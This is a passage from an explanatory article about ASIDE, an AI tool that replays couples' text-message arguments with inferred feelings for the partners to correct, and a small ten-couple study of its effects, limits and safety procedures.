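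ASIDE works from the couple's text messages, which neither person can alter. An AI model picks out the important moments, usually 5 to 12, and guesses what each person was feeling. Working alone, each partner corrects the guesses about themselves and then edits the guesses about the other. Neither sees the other's changes until both have finished. They then watch a cartoon replay of the argument together, with the edited thoughts in bubbles. Afterwards, cards show where one person's account of their feelings differs from the other's reading of them. One woman had taken her partner's suggestion to cool down for a bit as the start of a long silence, and discovered that he had meant a short pause.

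Ten couples tried it on real conflicts that were more than a week old. After a session of about an hour, their median confidence that they understood their partner had risen from 4.17 to 5.33 out of 7, and their empathic concern from 5.83 to 6.33. Perspective-taking and willingness to engage with the conflict rose less, or less consistently, and those changes were not statistically significant. The partners may have become more confident without understanding each other more accurately. The study also had no control group, so an hour of structured reflection without AI might have done as much.

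Participants accepted 65% of the AI's guesses about their own feelings and 69% of its guesses about their partner's. They could check guesses about themselves against memory, but they had much less evidence about their partner's feelings and may have accepted those guesses because they sounded plausible. In ASIDE, the partner can correct such a guess within the hour, but when a private assistant explains Ben to Ana, its guess may go uncorrected for months.

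Not everyone welcomed the help. One man said the quarrel was between the two of them and "suddenly it felt like a third party had entered". A woman thought the AI made their argument sound harsher than it had been. Another participant doubted that understanding the last conflict would change how she behaved in the next one.

ASIDE also depends on both people being willing and safe. Zhang and colleagues excluded couples with partner violence or severe distress, because revealing private feelings could put someone at risk. For future tools, they propose asking each partner separately whether they want to take part, letting either withhold particular feelings or leave, and stopping the joint viewing if one person seems to be coercing the other. Their study had a procedure for pausing or ending a session that became too heated, but they didn't have to use it in any of the ten sessions.
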